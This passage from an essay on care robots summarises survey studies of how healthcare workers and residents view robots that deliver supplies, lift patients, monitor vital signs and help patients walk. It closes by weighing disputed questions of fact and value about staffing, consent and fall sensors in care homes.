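Participants disagreed, however, about the walk back. Some residents wanted to return alone, one because they didn't want to burden the robot. A caregiver objected that some residents can't judge the danger, and that safety must then come first. The remark about burdening the robot also shows that people may accept or refuse a machine's help out of politeness towards it, which is a poor basis for consent.

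For *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), Londoño, Baumann and colleagues recruited 298 people with experience in or links to healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four robots and rated them from 1 to 7.

| Robot's task | Overall rating, US | Overall rating, Mexico and Chile | Intention to use, US | Intention to use, Mexico and Chile |
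|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 5.8 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Helping patients into bed | 5.5 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Monitoring vital signs | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Helping patients walk | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Participants liked the robots much more than they expected to use them, with only small differences between robots. In written answers, many insisted that staff must be able to step in. One said the lifting robot would save little time because somebody would still have to watch it. Participants were also sceptical about robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was. The same concern applies to dementia care.

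Care workers in other studies have expressed similar views, according to an evidence summary from the Australian aged-care research body ARIIA. They thought robots could help prevent falls by monitoring people, but they didn't want robots to replace the human side of care, and they feared that charging and cleaning them would add to their work. The general public used to be more hostile. Prescott cites a 2012 European survey in which 60% wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people, while only 7% wanted to ban military robots.

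These studies mostly asked whether people like robots, or what a good one should do. They didn't ask residents to choose between a robot now and a carer in forty minutes, the choice they face in a short-staffed home. Only five of the 23 people in Zhong and Schmiedel's study were residents, and the ratings in Londoño and colleagues' study came from people who would work with the robots rather than depend on them.

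### Disagreements about facts and about values

| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Would higher pay bring in enough carers? | Fact; the answer differs between countries, and between nurses and helpers |
| Do homes turn saved time into staff cuts? | Fact; few Japanese homes have done so yet |
| Do families visit less once there is a robot? | Fact |
| Does human contact matter to someone who can't tell the difference? | Value |
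| May a home override a refusal to keep a resident safe? | Mostly value, though it depends on how great the danger is |
| Should today's residents go without a useful machine to keep up the pressure for more staff? | Value, if the pressure would work |

This question divides people who agree about almost everything else. Someone who thinks that sensors give governments an excuse for understaffing has a reason to oppose them even where they help. But the person harmed by that opposition is the resident lying on the floor, who has no say in the campaign or the staffing. It is fairer to accept the sensor and oppose the staff cut. If a home has already lost its second night carer and can't replace her, it is too late to oppose the cut, and the residents are better off with the sensor, provided that the remaining carer keeps up her rounds.
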